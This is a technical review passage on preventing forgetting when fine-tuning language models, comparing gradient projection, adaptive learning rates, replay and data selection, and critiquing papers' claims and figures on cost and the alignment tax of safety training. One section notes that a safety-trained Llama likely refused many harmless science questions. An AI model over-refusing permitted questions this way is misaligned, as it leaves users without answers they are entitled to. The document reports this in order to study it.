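Wang and colleagues write that their projection enforces "absolute zero catastrophic forgetting" of the estimated pre-training distribution. They prove only that, of all vectors orthogonal to the reference, the projected gradient is the closest to the new gradient. This rules out harm only to first order, and only on the generated text. In their results, MMLU accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and subject group, by up to 5.4 points.

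The EOUPCT paper makes a similar claim of "absolute zero interference" for earlier fine-tuning tasks, but EOUPCT lost between 4.4 and 10.5 points on them. On emotion classification, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 81 just after it learned the task to 68 at the end of training. One stored gradient can't represent a whole task. Training also used AdamW, which can reintroduce a conflict if it rescales a gradient after projection.

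MMLU is also a narrow test of general ability. After training with OSFT, a model's MMLU score rose slightly while its arithmetic became much worse. EOUPCT could similarly damage abilities that MMLU doesn't measure.

### How much of this comes from projection?

Wang and colleagues also ran EOUPCT without the projection in step 6, and the next table compares forgetting on MMLU with and without it. The comparison probably covers only the science subjects, because the results for full EOUPCT match those for that group.

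| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-3B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| EOUPCT without projection against $g_{\text{pre}}$ | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Full EOUPCT | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

EOUPCT improves on LoRA by 3.8 points for Qwen3-4B, and projection accounts for 2.3 of them. For Gemma2-2B, projection accounts for only 1.8 of 7.5 points, so most of the improvement comes from the rest of the method. The science group has 711 questions, so 2.3 points is about 16 questions.

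Removing any one of four components from the Qwen3-4B version increased forgetting by 1.3 to 3.4 points. These increases add up to 9.4 points, far more than the total improvement, so the components evidently depend on one another and their contributions can't be cleanly separated. A more informative test would keep the projection and leave out the distillation gradient in step 7, but the published comparison doesn't include this.

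### Does conflict predict what a model forgets?

EOUPCT relies on the idea that a conflict with the reference gradient predicts forgetting, and there is good evidence for this. Yang and colleagues tested five models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In all 20 cases, the model forgot more of the most strongly conflicting third of the old questions than of the least conflicting third. In nine cases, it forgot none of the least conflicting third.

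The ranking may partly reflect how confident the model was. When the model only just gets a question right, the gradient tends to be large, which makes the inner product larger, and a small change can also make its answer wrong.

Yang and colleagues use this analysis in their method, Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL). At each step, CPL freezes every parameter for which the slopes of the new and old losses have opposite signs, because changing it to lower the new loss would raise the old one.

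For example, if the new gradient is (3, 1) and the old one is (−1, 1), CPL keeps only the second parameter's update, (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, this lowers both losses by 0.1. Projection gives (2, 2), which lowers the new loss by 0.8 and leaves the old loss unchanged.

The researchers compared CPL with three projection methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They measured the share of previously wrong answers that became right ("learned") and the share of previously right answers that became wrong ("forgotten").

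| Method | General knowledge: learned | General knowledge: forgotten | Medical exams: learned | Medical exams: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
| Gradient Projection Memory | 24.4% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 45.2% |
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | 18.9% | 0.7% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| A-GEM | 19.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| CPL | 24.8% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 0.0% |

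A-GEM and Orthogonal Gradient Descent almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned about a fifth to a quarter fewer new answers. CPL did not reduce new learning in this way. This is surprising because, to first order, the projected step reduces the new loss at least as much as any other step of the same length that does not increase the old loss. Differences in the training settings may have contributed.

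However, this was an ideal case, because the methods had access to all the questions later used to measure forgetting. In another test, CPL could use only about half of them, and the researchers measured forgetting on the rest. CPL no longer prevented all forgetting, but it still did better than replay. The model forgot 26.0% of the unseen general-knowledge questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4% with replay and 10.9% with CPL. For medical questions, the figures were 50.4%, 20.4% and 11.6%. The unseen questions came from the same datasets as the ones CPL used, so we can't tell whether other abilities would survive.

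### Smaller or better-timed steps

Lowering the learning rate requires no reference data. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it can greatly reduce the loss of general abilities while keeping comparable performance in the new domain. The paper recommends a small learning rate and, for a better balance, a method called TALR, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

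This works less well when the unlikely tokens are what the model has to learn. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tested both remedies by teaching models facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these fictional authors and the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general abilities | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general abilities |
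|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH is the method that the researchers propose. It changes the learning rate during training according to the current loss on the new data:

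$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}}.$$

To first order, a step can raise the old loss by at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the new gradient, and that length is at most a constant times the square root of the new loss. Dividing the learning rate by the square root of the new loss, as this formula does, therefore keeps the limit on forgetting the same at every step. If the new loss falls from 4 to 0.25, for example, the learning rate quadruples. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

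This limit covers the worst case and doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients, which is the only thing that projection changes. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, whose step length depends much less on the length of the gradient. The main evidence for FINCH is therefore its experimental results, which are strong. Over three tasks and two models, the average drops in benchmark scores added up to 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH.

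After Qwen3-4B learned the facts about the authors, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, still fell by 2.6 points with FINCH, compared with 13.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The model's stated confidence in its answers also became less reliable with both methods.

### Tokens that the new data never use

Some forgetting comes from tokens that are missing from the new data. A language model has an output embedding for each token, a vector whose inner product with the model's internal state $h$ gives the token's score. When a token is not the correct next one, the gradient for its embedding is $p\,h$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token, so training lowers its score. Training pushes the embedding in the other direction only when the token is correct, which never happens if the token is missing from the new data.

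The gradient on an absent token's embedding is tiny but consistent. Adam divides each update by the gradient's usual size, so the embedding moves about as fast as other parameters.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) tested this explanation by freezing different parts of six models while training them on Korean text. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding entries with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the rise in loss on English text and code, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding entries of the input embeddings made almost no difference. The sixth model collapsed at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

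Han and colleagues' remedy is to raise $\epsilon$, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only. An entry whose gradient is usually about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ then moves at 0.05% of the full rate instead of 83%. In seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean as well or nearly as well as before. The change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting when models trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they had already learned.

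In principle, projection could also prevent this drift. When an absent token is the correct prediction in old text, the old gradient for its embedding is $(p - 1)h$, which conflicts with the new gradient if the contexts are similar. But the new gradient is tiny until Adam enlarges it, so a method that projects before Adam would barely detect the conflict. Projecting Adam's output should work better if the reference data contain the missing tokens.

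LoRA usually avoids the problem by leaving the output embeddings frozen, so this kind of drift is unlikely to explain the forgetting in the EOUPCT experiments, which used LoRA. When Han and colleagues let LoRA train these embeddings in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the average rise in loss on old text went from 0.12 to 2.82.

### Replay and gradient alignment

Replay works very well when suitable old data are available. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* combined replay with a learning rate that rises again when new data arrive and then decays. The resulting models matched the final loss and average benchmark score of models retrained from scratch on all the data. This held for a 405-million-parameter model that switched from English to German data and a 10-billion-parameter model that switched from one English dataset to another.

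In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments with Qwen2.5 0.5B, even 1% replay removed 28% of the forgetting. The change to $\epsilon$ removed 70%, and the two together removed 80%.

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, combine replay with a method that makes conflicts rarer. The model takes several ordinary steps and then moves only part of the way from its starting point to where those steps ended. Suppose it takes one step against $g_1$ and then computes the gradient of a second batch. That gradient is about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the second loss's Hessian. Averaged over both possible orders of the batches, the extra term is

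$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

A step against this term increases the inner product of the two gradients, so the model drifts towards parameters where the batches conflict less. Ordinary training has the same term, but moving only part of the way allows larger individual steps, which increase its influence. Unlike projection, which changes a step when gradients conflict, gradient alignment is meant to make conflicts less common.

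Abbes and colleagues found that gradient alignment improved both retention and learning with almost no extra computation, and that it worked well together with replay. They also concluded that a larger model is a better use of computing power than a high rate of replay, but a worse use than a low rate.

### The missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared EOUPCT only with LoRA and its variants, all at the same initial learning rate. They didn't test replay, a KL penalty or a lower learning rate. The lower rate is the most important omission, because it adds no computation per step, while EOUPCT took twice as long to train as ordinary LoRA. The main experiments on FINCH and on the change to $\epsilon$ don't include a projection method. Yang and colleagues compared several projection methods on the same language model, but didn't include them in the test with replay and unseen questions.

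A particularly useful experiment would be to train on EOUPCT's generated text once with projection and once with a fixed weight on the distillation loss, after tuning the weight and both learning rates. Both versions would use the same kind of reference data, so if projection still did better, that would be good evidence that projection itself helps.

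## What does projecting at every step cost, and can the cost be cut?

Projection can add less than 10% to training time or make training 35 times slower. The projection itself takes little compute. Most of the added time and memory goes to computing and storing separate gradients, so the overhead depends on how many gradients a method needs and how often it recomputes them. Averaging the reference gradients, refreshing them less often, and using vectors smaller than the full gradient all reduce this overhead. Orthogonal Gradient Selection compares gradients before training starts, but nobody has shown that it protects a model as well as projection does.

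### Extra backward passes

Ordinary joint training adds up the losses and computes the gradient of the total in one backward pass. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task. In the CelebA face dataset, every image is labeled for all 40 tasks, so each PCGrad step runs one forward pass and 40 backward passes on the same images. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a step should take about as long as 1 + 40 × 2 = 81 forward passes instead of 3, or 27 times as long as in joint training. Kurin and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 35 times.

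If each example belongs to only one task, computing a separate gradient for each task doesn't have to add much arithmetic, because each example still goes through the network once. But the hardware processes many small batches less efficiently than one large one.

Using a reference gradient for an old ability always adds computation because it requires extra examples. A reference batch as large as the training batch roughly doubles the compute per step. A smaller batch takes less compute, but its gradient is noisier, which makes the projection less effective.

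Inner products take very little computation by comparison. Training a language model on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, and an inner product takes two. An inner product therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on one token, and a batch usually has many thousands of tokens.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of tasks. PCGrad compares each of $T$ working copies with $T-1$ other gradients, which makes 2 comparisons for two tasks and 1,560 for 40. A program can avoid about half of these. Every working copy is a weighted sum of the original gradients, so the program can calculate every projection from the originals' squared lengths and the inner products between them.

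*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad separately to each module of a language model. This took about 163 seconds of a roughly 30-hour training run, or 0.15%. The figure seems to cover only the projections, not the separate backward passes.

### Storage and communication

A gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. With LoRA, a rank-16 adapter needs only 16 parameters for each input and each output of a weight matrix. For all the linear layers in Llama-3.1-8B, that adds up to about 42 million parameters, or 84 MB per gradient.

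| Separate gradients | All 8 billion parameters | Rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 84 MB |
| 2 | 32 GB | 168 MB |
| 10 | 160 GB | 840 MB |
| 40 | 640 GB | 3.4 GB |

These figures double if a program also keeps every projected copy until the end of the step, as the memory formula in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* assumes. The program can avoid most of that extra memory use by adding each copy to a running total as soon as it is finished.

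Large models are usually trained on several GPUs, each of which can hold a slice of every gradient. Three task gradients and their three projected copies take up 96 GB, which is 12 GB per GPU when split across eight GPUs.

Splitting the gradients across GPUs also makes the inner products easy to distribute. Each GPU computes the inner product of its own slices, which is a single number, and the GPUs then add these numbers together. In the running example, with gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), a GPU with the first coordinates gets −3 and a GPU with the second gets 0. Once both have the total, −3, each can project its own slice.

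Combining the gradients themselves takes far more communication. GPUs that process different examples have to add up their gradients before each step. Ordinary training can do this once, for the summed loss, but PCGrad has to do it once per task because checking for conflicts requires each task's complete gradient. With ten tasks and full fine-tuning, the GPUs combine ten 16 GB gradients per step instead of one.

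### Measured times for PCGrad

Kurin and colleagues timed PCGrad against a plain sum of the losses on the same hardware.

| Data | Tasks | Plain sum | PCGrad | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST | 2 | 3.6 seconds per epoch | 3.9 seconds per epoch | 1.1 times |
| CityScapes | 2 | – | – | 1.3 times |
| CelebA | 40 | – | – | about 35 times |
| Simulated robot tasks | 50 | 15 hours | 9 days | 14 times |

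Peché and colleagues' network for ten video-game tasks falls between these, since PCGrad took about three times as long as equal weights.

These times weaken the argument for using PCGrad to avoid a search for loss weights. One PCGrad run on CelebA takes as long as 35 ordinary runs. Royer and colleagues' search used 12 networks in parallel and one final run, so it would have taken less compute. The argument is much stronger with two tasks, where PCGrad adds less time than a second ordinary run would take.

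### Comparing smaller gradients

Many multi-task networks have a large shared part followed by a small output layer for each task. Some methods measure conflict between tasks using the gradient of each loss with respect to the shared part's outputs, which requires backpropagating only through the small output layers. They use these gradients to choose a weight for each task, then update the shared part with a single backward pass on the weighted loss.

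Kurin and colleagues found that three methods using this shortcut took 1.05 to 2.4 times as long as a plain sum on CelebA. On CityScapes, the same methods took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long, which was slower than PCGrad, because the shared outputs were large compared with the number of parameters.

The shortcut can also miss a conflict. Suppose two losses have gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1) with respect to the shared outputs. Their inner product is 1, so the shortcut detects no conflict. But if the second output changes three times as fast as its parameter, the gradients with respect to the parameters are (2, 3) and (1, −3). Their inner product is −7, so the losses do conflict.

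*When Losses Align* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to choose loss weights for recurrent networks. It stores each loss's gradient only with respect to the embedding, the vector that the network produces for its input. An epoch took 34% longer on average across five datasets. On two of them, the method used 2.8 and 3.7 times as much memory as ordinary training, because the networks were small compared with the extra gradients.

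Methods that protect input directions, such as Gradient Projection Memory, can save work in a different way. They don't need a reference gradient, so they have no extra backward pass, but they still have to project a large matrix in every layer. One example's gradient for a layer is the output slopes times the input, $\delta x^\top$. If $P$ is the matrix that removes the protected directions, then

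$$(\delta x^\top)P = \delta\,(Px)^\top.$$

A program can therefore project the inputs before computing the gradient and get the same result. This takes less arithmetic if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has outputs.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) applies its gradient constraint to the layer inputs in this way. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average training step rose from 0.18 to 0.24 seconds (33%) on one benchmark and from 0.16 to 0.20 seconds (25%) on another. The method also needs a consolidation phase after each task, which took 15 to 38 seconds, or 63 to 139 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model.

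### One reference gradient for all old tasks

At every step, GEM computes a separate reference gradient for each old task, while A-GEM computes one for all of them together. For 20 old tasks and an 8-billion-parameter model, GEM would store 320 GB of reference gradients and A-GEM 16 GB. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the following training times in seconds.

| Method | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | Bird species | Animal species |
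|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 186 | 105 | 54 | 4,123 |
| A-GEM | 477 | 449 | 420 | 5,221 |
| GEM | 3,442 | 5,238 | – | – |

A-GEM is reported to be about 100 times faster than GEM, but these times show a much smaller difference. A-GEM took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training on the digits and 4.3 times as long on CIFAR-100. One extra gradient might be expected to double the time. The increase was larger than that, probably because the reference batches were much larger than the training batches. Each training batch had 10 examples, while the reference batch had up to 256 on the digits and 1,300 on CIFAR-100.

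### Refreshing the reference less often

A method can also reuse a reference gradient for several steps, but the protection weakens as the parameters move away from where the gradient was computed. Sun and colleagues do this in OGPSA, which projects safety-training gradients against reference gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness. They timed supervised fine-tuning with the reference gradients recomputed every 30 steps.

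| Method | Training time | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 1 h 49 min | 3.97 million |
| With OGPSA | 2 h 56 min | 4.39 million |
| With replay of general data | 4 h 05 min | 25.21 million |

OGPSA took 61% longer than plain training but processed only 11% more tokens. The run had about 234 steps, so it refreshed the reference about eight times. If time were proportional to tokens, the reference examples would account for about 12 of the extra 67 minutes. The other 55 minutes are about 14 seconds per step. Sun and colleagues don't break the time down, but much of the extra time may come from handling the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs. Projection can evidently be slow even though it needs little arithmetic, and a better implementation might save more time than refreshing the reference less often.

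OGPSA was faster than replay, but this form of replay took a lot of compute because general data made up about 84% of the tokens. Replaying 1% or 5% would take only slightly longer than plain training, though this comparison doesn't show whether it would preserve as much.

They also varied the refresh interval during preference optimisation on Qwen2.5 7B. The second column of the next table is an estimate of how many reference examples the model processes per 100 training examples, assuming that each refresh uses all 400 reference examples. That assumption fits the token counts above. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, and IFEval measures how well it follows instructions.

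| Refresh interval | Reference examples per 100 | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 44.8 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| No projection | 0 | 63.6 | 1.57 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Every 2 steps | 156 | 80.6 | 3.49 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 64 | 72.6 | 3.35 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Every 10 steps | 32 | 65.0 | 2.91 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Never | 4 | 65.1 | 1.50 | 74.9 | 60.8 |

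Refreshing the reference more often helped with factual questions and, more surprisingly, with safety. But MMLU was highest when the reference never changed, and refreshing every 2 steps gave the worst score for following instructions. Refreshing every 5 steps seems a reasonable compromise, but the results have no error bars, and the best interval depends on which score matters most.

The refresh interval mattered less in supervised fine-tuning. SimpleQA accuracy was 3.68% with a refresh every 5 steps, 3.56% with one every 15 and 3.61% with one every 30, but 1.02% with no refresh. Refreshing every 30 steps instead of every 5 therefore kept nearly all of the accuracy gain with a sixth of the reference computation.

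### Choosing data instead of changing gradients

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid all of projection's added computation during training. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Selection (OGS), chooses training examples whose gradients are already close to orthogonal to a general-ability gradient. They measure this with a small model from the same family, using Qwen3-0.6B to choose examples for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for Llama-3.1-8B.

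1. Compute the small model's reference gradient on 400 general examples: 150 arithmetic problems, 150 knowledge questions and 100 instructions.
2. Group the candidate training data into clusters and measure the cosine $c$ between the examples' gradients and the reference. The orthogonality score is $1 - |c|$ and the conflict score is $-c$.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule that picks the cluster for the next batch. The policy earns a reward when the small model improves in the new domain and a penalty when its general ability falls. The penalty grows if the model forgets more than a set limit.
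4. Let the policy choose the data for the large model and fine-tune it in the ordinary way.

OGS is partly a replay method, because its policy mixes domain examples that have high orthogonality scores with general examples that have high conflict scores. The policy is meant to use more general examples early in training and more domain examples later.

The orthogonality score is 0.29 for a gradient with a cosine of −0.71 to the reference and also for one with a cosine of +0.71, even though training on the second would improve general ability. Zhang and colleagues prove that, to first order, the best examples to select are those whose gradients agree most with the reference. That supports using the conflict score, but it doesn't justify preferring orthogonal examples. The proof also covers only the general loss, so the "best" examples might teach the model nothing about medicine.

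Choosing nearly orthogonal examples also protects less than projecting the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 64 examples whose gradients each have length 1 and a cosine of −0.1 to the reference, but otherwise point in unrelated directions. Each example has an orthogonality score of 0.9. When the gradients are summed, the unrelated parts partly cancel while the small conflicts add up, so the sum has a cosine of about −0.63 to the reference, a conflict that projection would remove.

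### How well does OGS work?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on medical, legal and financial questions. The next table shows average accuracy in those domains and on three general benchmarks covering arithmetic, knowledge and science. All methods except the first used 10% of the data. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of the target domain, and GrADS selects examples with gradients of moderate length.

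| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: domain | Llama-3.1-8B: general | Qwen3-8B: domain | Qwen3-8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 61.6% | 53.1% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Random 10% | 47.9% | 59.0% | 51.9% | 69.1% |
| LESS | 55.3% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| GrADS | 55.8% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| OGS | 57.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 72.1% |

OGS scored highest among the selection methods on both measures. Its domain accuracy was still about 4 points below that of training on all the data, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable or better. With 30% of the data, OGS caught up, reaching domain accuracy of 62.2% on Llama and 66.1% on Qwen, while its general accuracy stayed 6 to 10 points above that of full-data training.

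Much of the gain in general accuracy comes from training on less data. On Llama, OGS scored 8.9 points higher than full-data training, while training on a random 10% of the data scored 5.9 points higher. On Qwen, the gains were 11.8 and 8.8 points. The results don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the models forgot under any method.

Replay also accounts for part of OGS's lead over the other selection methods. On arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, OGS scored 68.5% with replay and 66.8% without it, the same as GrADS. A fairer test would give GrADS and LESS some replayed data too.

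The small model's scores seem good enough for selection, even though its cosines correlate only moderately with the large model's (a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 within a model family). When Zhang and colleagues computed the scores on Qwen3-8B itself, domain accuracy rose by at most half a point and general accuracy by 0.2, while selection took 24.5 GPU hours instead of 1.6.

### Is OGS cheaper than projection?

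Zhang and colleagues put the overhead of OGS at 8% and that of projecting during training at about 100%. They derive the second figure by assuming that projection needs a full extra gradient on the large model at every step. They didn't time a projection method, and their appendix gives times only for data selection. OGPSA's measured overhead is 61%, which shows that a method with rare refreshes can have less overhead than they assumed.

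The 8% is close to the ratio of the two models' sizes, 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, as the paper's formula predicts. But the formula assumes that the large model trains on as many examples as the small one scores. In the experiments, the large model made three passes over 10% of the data, equivalent to 0.3 passes over all of it. Scoring all the data with the small model takes about as much compute as 0.075 passes with the large one. That is 25% of the compute used to train the large model, not counting the compute for training the policy.

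OGS can still use much less compute than training on all the data. In the same units, full-data training takes 3 passes, or about 6 with a full reference gradient at every step, while OGS takes about 0.375 plus the policy. Most of the reduction comes from using less data, though. Projection on a random 10% of the data would take about 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it would work better or worse than OGS. Their main comparisons are all with other ways of choosing data.

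Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For OGS without replay, general accuracy is 53.0% in the text and 71.2% in the tables. For the full method on Qwen3-8B, domain accuracy is 62.1% in three tables and 60.2% in another. If 60.2% is right, OGS's lead over GrADS in domain accuracy is 0.6 points, not 2.5.

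## Can safety training be added without losing general ability?

Safety training often makes a language model worse at other things, and gradient projection can prevent much of that loss. In the best results, models became much harder to misuse while their scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed. It is less clear whether projection is necessary, because researchers in these studies put little effort into tuning simpler remedies such as replay and the KL penalty.

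Researchers have used projection in three ways to preserve general ability during safety training. OGPSA strips each safety update of the directions that affect helpfulness and truthfulness. Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) confines reinforcement learning to input directions that general tasks barely use. Unlearning methods delete dangerous or private knowledge and use projection to limit the damage to everything else.

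### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safe. Sun and colleagues, who introduced OGPSA, define it as the model's score on general benchmarks before safety training minus its score afterwards. They regard interference between gradients as only one of its causes. The choice of training data and how readily the model learns to refuse also matter.

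The size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured three tasks after training with a variant of DPO. Scores fell by 0.55 points on information extraction, 3.52 points on a task involving JSON (a format for structured data), and 30.16 points on a routing task. Testing only extraction would therefore have shown almost no tax. The routing score fell the most in all eight runs.

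### How OGPSA works

OGPSA represents general ability with 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 examples of truthful ones. It computes one reference gradient from each set and refreshes both every few steps. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns the two gradients into directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. At every training step, OGPSA removes both directions from the safety gradient:

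$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - (g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

Suppose the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−2, 1, 2). The protected directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the projected gradient is (0, 0, 2). To first order, a step in the opposite direction to the projected gradient changes neither reference loss.

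Averaging the two reference gradients into one would protect less because, as in A-GEM, the average can hide a conflict with one of them.

Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient gives the steepest descent that the constraints allow. Let $v$ be any permitted direction of length 1, so $v$ is orthogonal to both reference gradients. Split the safety gradient $g$ into a part $g_\parallel$ inside the protected subspace and a part $g_\perp$ at right angles to it. Since $g_\parallel \cdot v = 0$, the safety loss changes along $v$ at the rate

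$$g\cdot v = g_\perp\cdot v \ \ge\ -\lVert g_\perp\rVert.$$

The rate reaches this limit when $v$ points opposite to $g_\perp$. In the example, the safety loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit of distance, compared with 3 for the original gradient.

Like Orthogonal Gradient Descent, OGPSA projects the new gradient whether or not it conflicts with the reference gradients. If the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the only reference gradient is (1, 0), an ordinary step lowers both losses. OGPSA reduces the update to (0, 1), which no longer lowers the reference loss and lowers the safety loss by only half as much.

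### Results on individual benchmarks

Sun and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had some safety training. They trained these models further on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful and harmless answers, with refusals written by GPT-4o mini as the target answers. They tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and SFT followed by DPO.

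In the next table, the WildChat column shows how often the model refused toxic messages from real users. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, SimpleQA measures factual accuracy, and IFEval measures instruction following. Higher is better in every column.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
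| SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.79 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.61 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 1.57 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 49.4 | 3.35 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.53 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.03 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama, original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| SFT | 97.3 | 50.0 | 0.72 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
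| SFT with OGPSA | 94.8 | 47.0 | 2.88 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 0.25 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 38.4 | 3.05 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.28 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.28 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

OGPSA helped most clearly with instruction following, where it scored higher than the unprojected method in all six comparisons. After DPO, Llama's IFEval score fell by 26.1 points without projection and by 3.5 points with it. The effect on MMLU was mostly small, and for Qwen it was negative in two of the three comparisons.

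OGPSA made Llama less safe on both StrongReject and WildChat in all three comparisons, so some of the ability it preserved may reflect weaker safety training. But it improved both scores for Qwen with DPO, and it raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmful questions in five of the six comparisons.

The safety training also made the model more resistant to an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests with the original Qwen model, 54% after DPO, and 24% after DPO with OGPSA.

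None of these tests directly measures whether a model refuses harmless questions. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but Sun and colleagues used only the harmful ones. The omission matters because every safety example trained the model to refuse. After SFT and then DPO with LoRA, Llama resisted almost every jailbreak. But it scored 10.3% on GPQA, a set of hard four-choice science questions where random guessing would score about 25%. The model probably refused many of the questions or failed to answer in the right format.

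### Why the average gain misleads

Sun and colleagues summarise their results with an "average gain", the average percentage change from the original model's score across ten benchmarks. For Llama trained with SFT and then DPO, OGPSA raised this figure from 19.7% to 33.0%. Because the changes are relative to the original scores, a small change in a very low score can have a large effect on the average.

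Llama's original SimpleQA score was 1.90%. It rose to 3.28% with OGPSA, which counts as a 73% gain, and fell to 0.28% without it, which counts as an 85% loss. This difference of three percentage points accounts for more than OGPSA's entire lead in the average. WildChat has the opposite effect. Llama originally refused only 15.8% of the toxic messages, so plain training's higher refusal rate adds a lot to its average.

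| Benchmarks in the average | SFT, then DPO | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 19.7% | 33.0% |
| Without SimpleQA | 31.4% | 28.6% |
| Without SimpleQA and WildChat | 0.8% | 8.4% |

Removing the two benchmarks from the average, one after the other, changes the ranking twice. For Qwen with the same training, leaving out SimpleQA cuts OGPSA's lead from 8.8 points to 1.4. Sun and colleagues rightly advise readers to check the individual scores too, but the paper's abstract reports only the averages.

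### Which directions need protection?

Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with Gradient Projection Memory on Qwen with SFT. OGPSA protects only two directions in a model with billions of parameters, while Gradient Projection Memory protects many input directions in every layer. OGPSA still scored slightly higher on IFEval, at 63.0 compared with 61.9, and plain SFT scored 57.3. The two methods were also close on MMLU and StrongReject. Gradient Projection Memory refused more of the toxic WildChat messages (61.6% compared with 57.6%) but scored lower on SimpleQA (1.06% compared with 3.61%). The SimpleQA gap again accounts for more than OGPSA's whole lead in average gain.

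The OGPSA paper also tested whether the method needs both of its directions. In the "mixed" version, one gradient came from the combined examples. HHH is a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Reference gradients | DPO: SimpleQA | DPO: IFEval | DPO: HHH | SFT: SimpleQA | SFT: IFEval | SFT: HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 63.2 | 87.5 | 0.79 | 57.3 | 88.3 |
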